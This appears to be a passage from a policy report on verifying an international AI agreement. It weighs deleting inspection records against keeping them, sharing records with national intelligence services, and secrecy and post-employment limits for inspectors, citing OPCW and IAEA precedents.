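Deleting old records prevents anyone from stealing them later, combining them with newer ones or analysing them with better methods. Deletion protects a secret most when it happens early, while the secret is still valuable, but early deletion also harms detection most. If the inspectorate in the invented case deleted meter readings after thirty days and found the hidden hall six months later, it could no longer show from its own records how long the 5,000 chips had been running.

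The inspectorate could quickly delete its copy of the raw readings and keep a hash, while the operator keeps the originals under joint custody so that a later investigation could reopen them. The operator should keep them for at least as long as a violation might plausibly stay hidden, which could be several years.

A promise to delete records is credible only if the other side can watch the deletion. When OPCW inspectors accidentally collect confidential information unrelated to their task, they must return it or destroy it under the inspected state's supervision. Nobody can supervise deletion in a foreign intelligence service's archive, so if an agreement gives raw records to governments, as Article X would, the operator should assume those governments will keep them permanently.

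#### Sharing with national intelligence

Inspectors benefit from national intelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA has used satellite images and documents from member states, including in its work on Iran's undeclared enrichment. If states could give intelligence to inspectors but received only conclusions in return, inspectors would keep this benefit and states couldn't add the inspectors' records to their own files. However, a state's analysts couldn't use those records to decide where to point a satellite next, so they might miss a secret site that the inspectors had no reason to visit.

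If an agreement sends records to governments, it can restrict who else receives them. Intelligence services commonly follow a third-party rule, under which recipients may not pass on shared information without the originator's permission. For AI, the most important third parties are the receiving state's own AI companies, which would gain the most from the records. Excluding them would make it harder to recognise a suspicious training run, because their engineers are among the people best able to do so. A state could recruit some of these engineers as full-time government analysts and restrict their return to industry, but its rival would have no reliable way to check that it enforced this restriction.

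#### Inspectors who change employer

Inspectors can still remember what was in the records after they are deleted. Under the OPCW annex, staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a separate duty not to disclose has no end date. But the organisation has limited power over former employees. It can censure them, refuse to rehire them or take away financial entitlements, and in serious cases it can waive their immunity so that a national court can act. After Douma, the OPCW introduced compulsory training and required staff to declare each year that they understood their obligations.

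Five years is longer than most of the eight secrets in an AI agreement would matter. The harder problem is that a former inspector could use a secret without disclosing it. Someone who had seen which research approach worked at one company could steer a new employer towards it without passing on any documents. A one- or two-year ban on working for competitors would prevent much of this, since most of the short-lived secrets matter for about that long.

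Such a ban would also make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier training, and less expert inspectors would miss more. If 40 inspectors served four-year terms followed by two-year bans, about 20 former inspectors would be barred from the industry at any time, probably on full pay. The agreement would then need 60 people, while IFP estimates that about 50 people work on AI verification worldwide.

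Secrecy rules can also keep an inspector from speaking up after finding a real violation or when they think the official conclusion is wrong. An agreement should therefore let inspectors take such concerns to a small panel with access to all the records. Because the panel's members could combine all those records, they should face the strictest limits on later employment.
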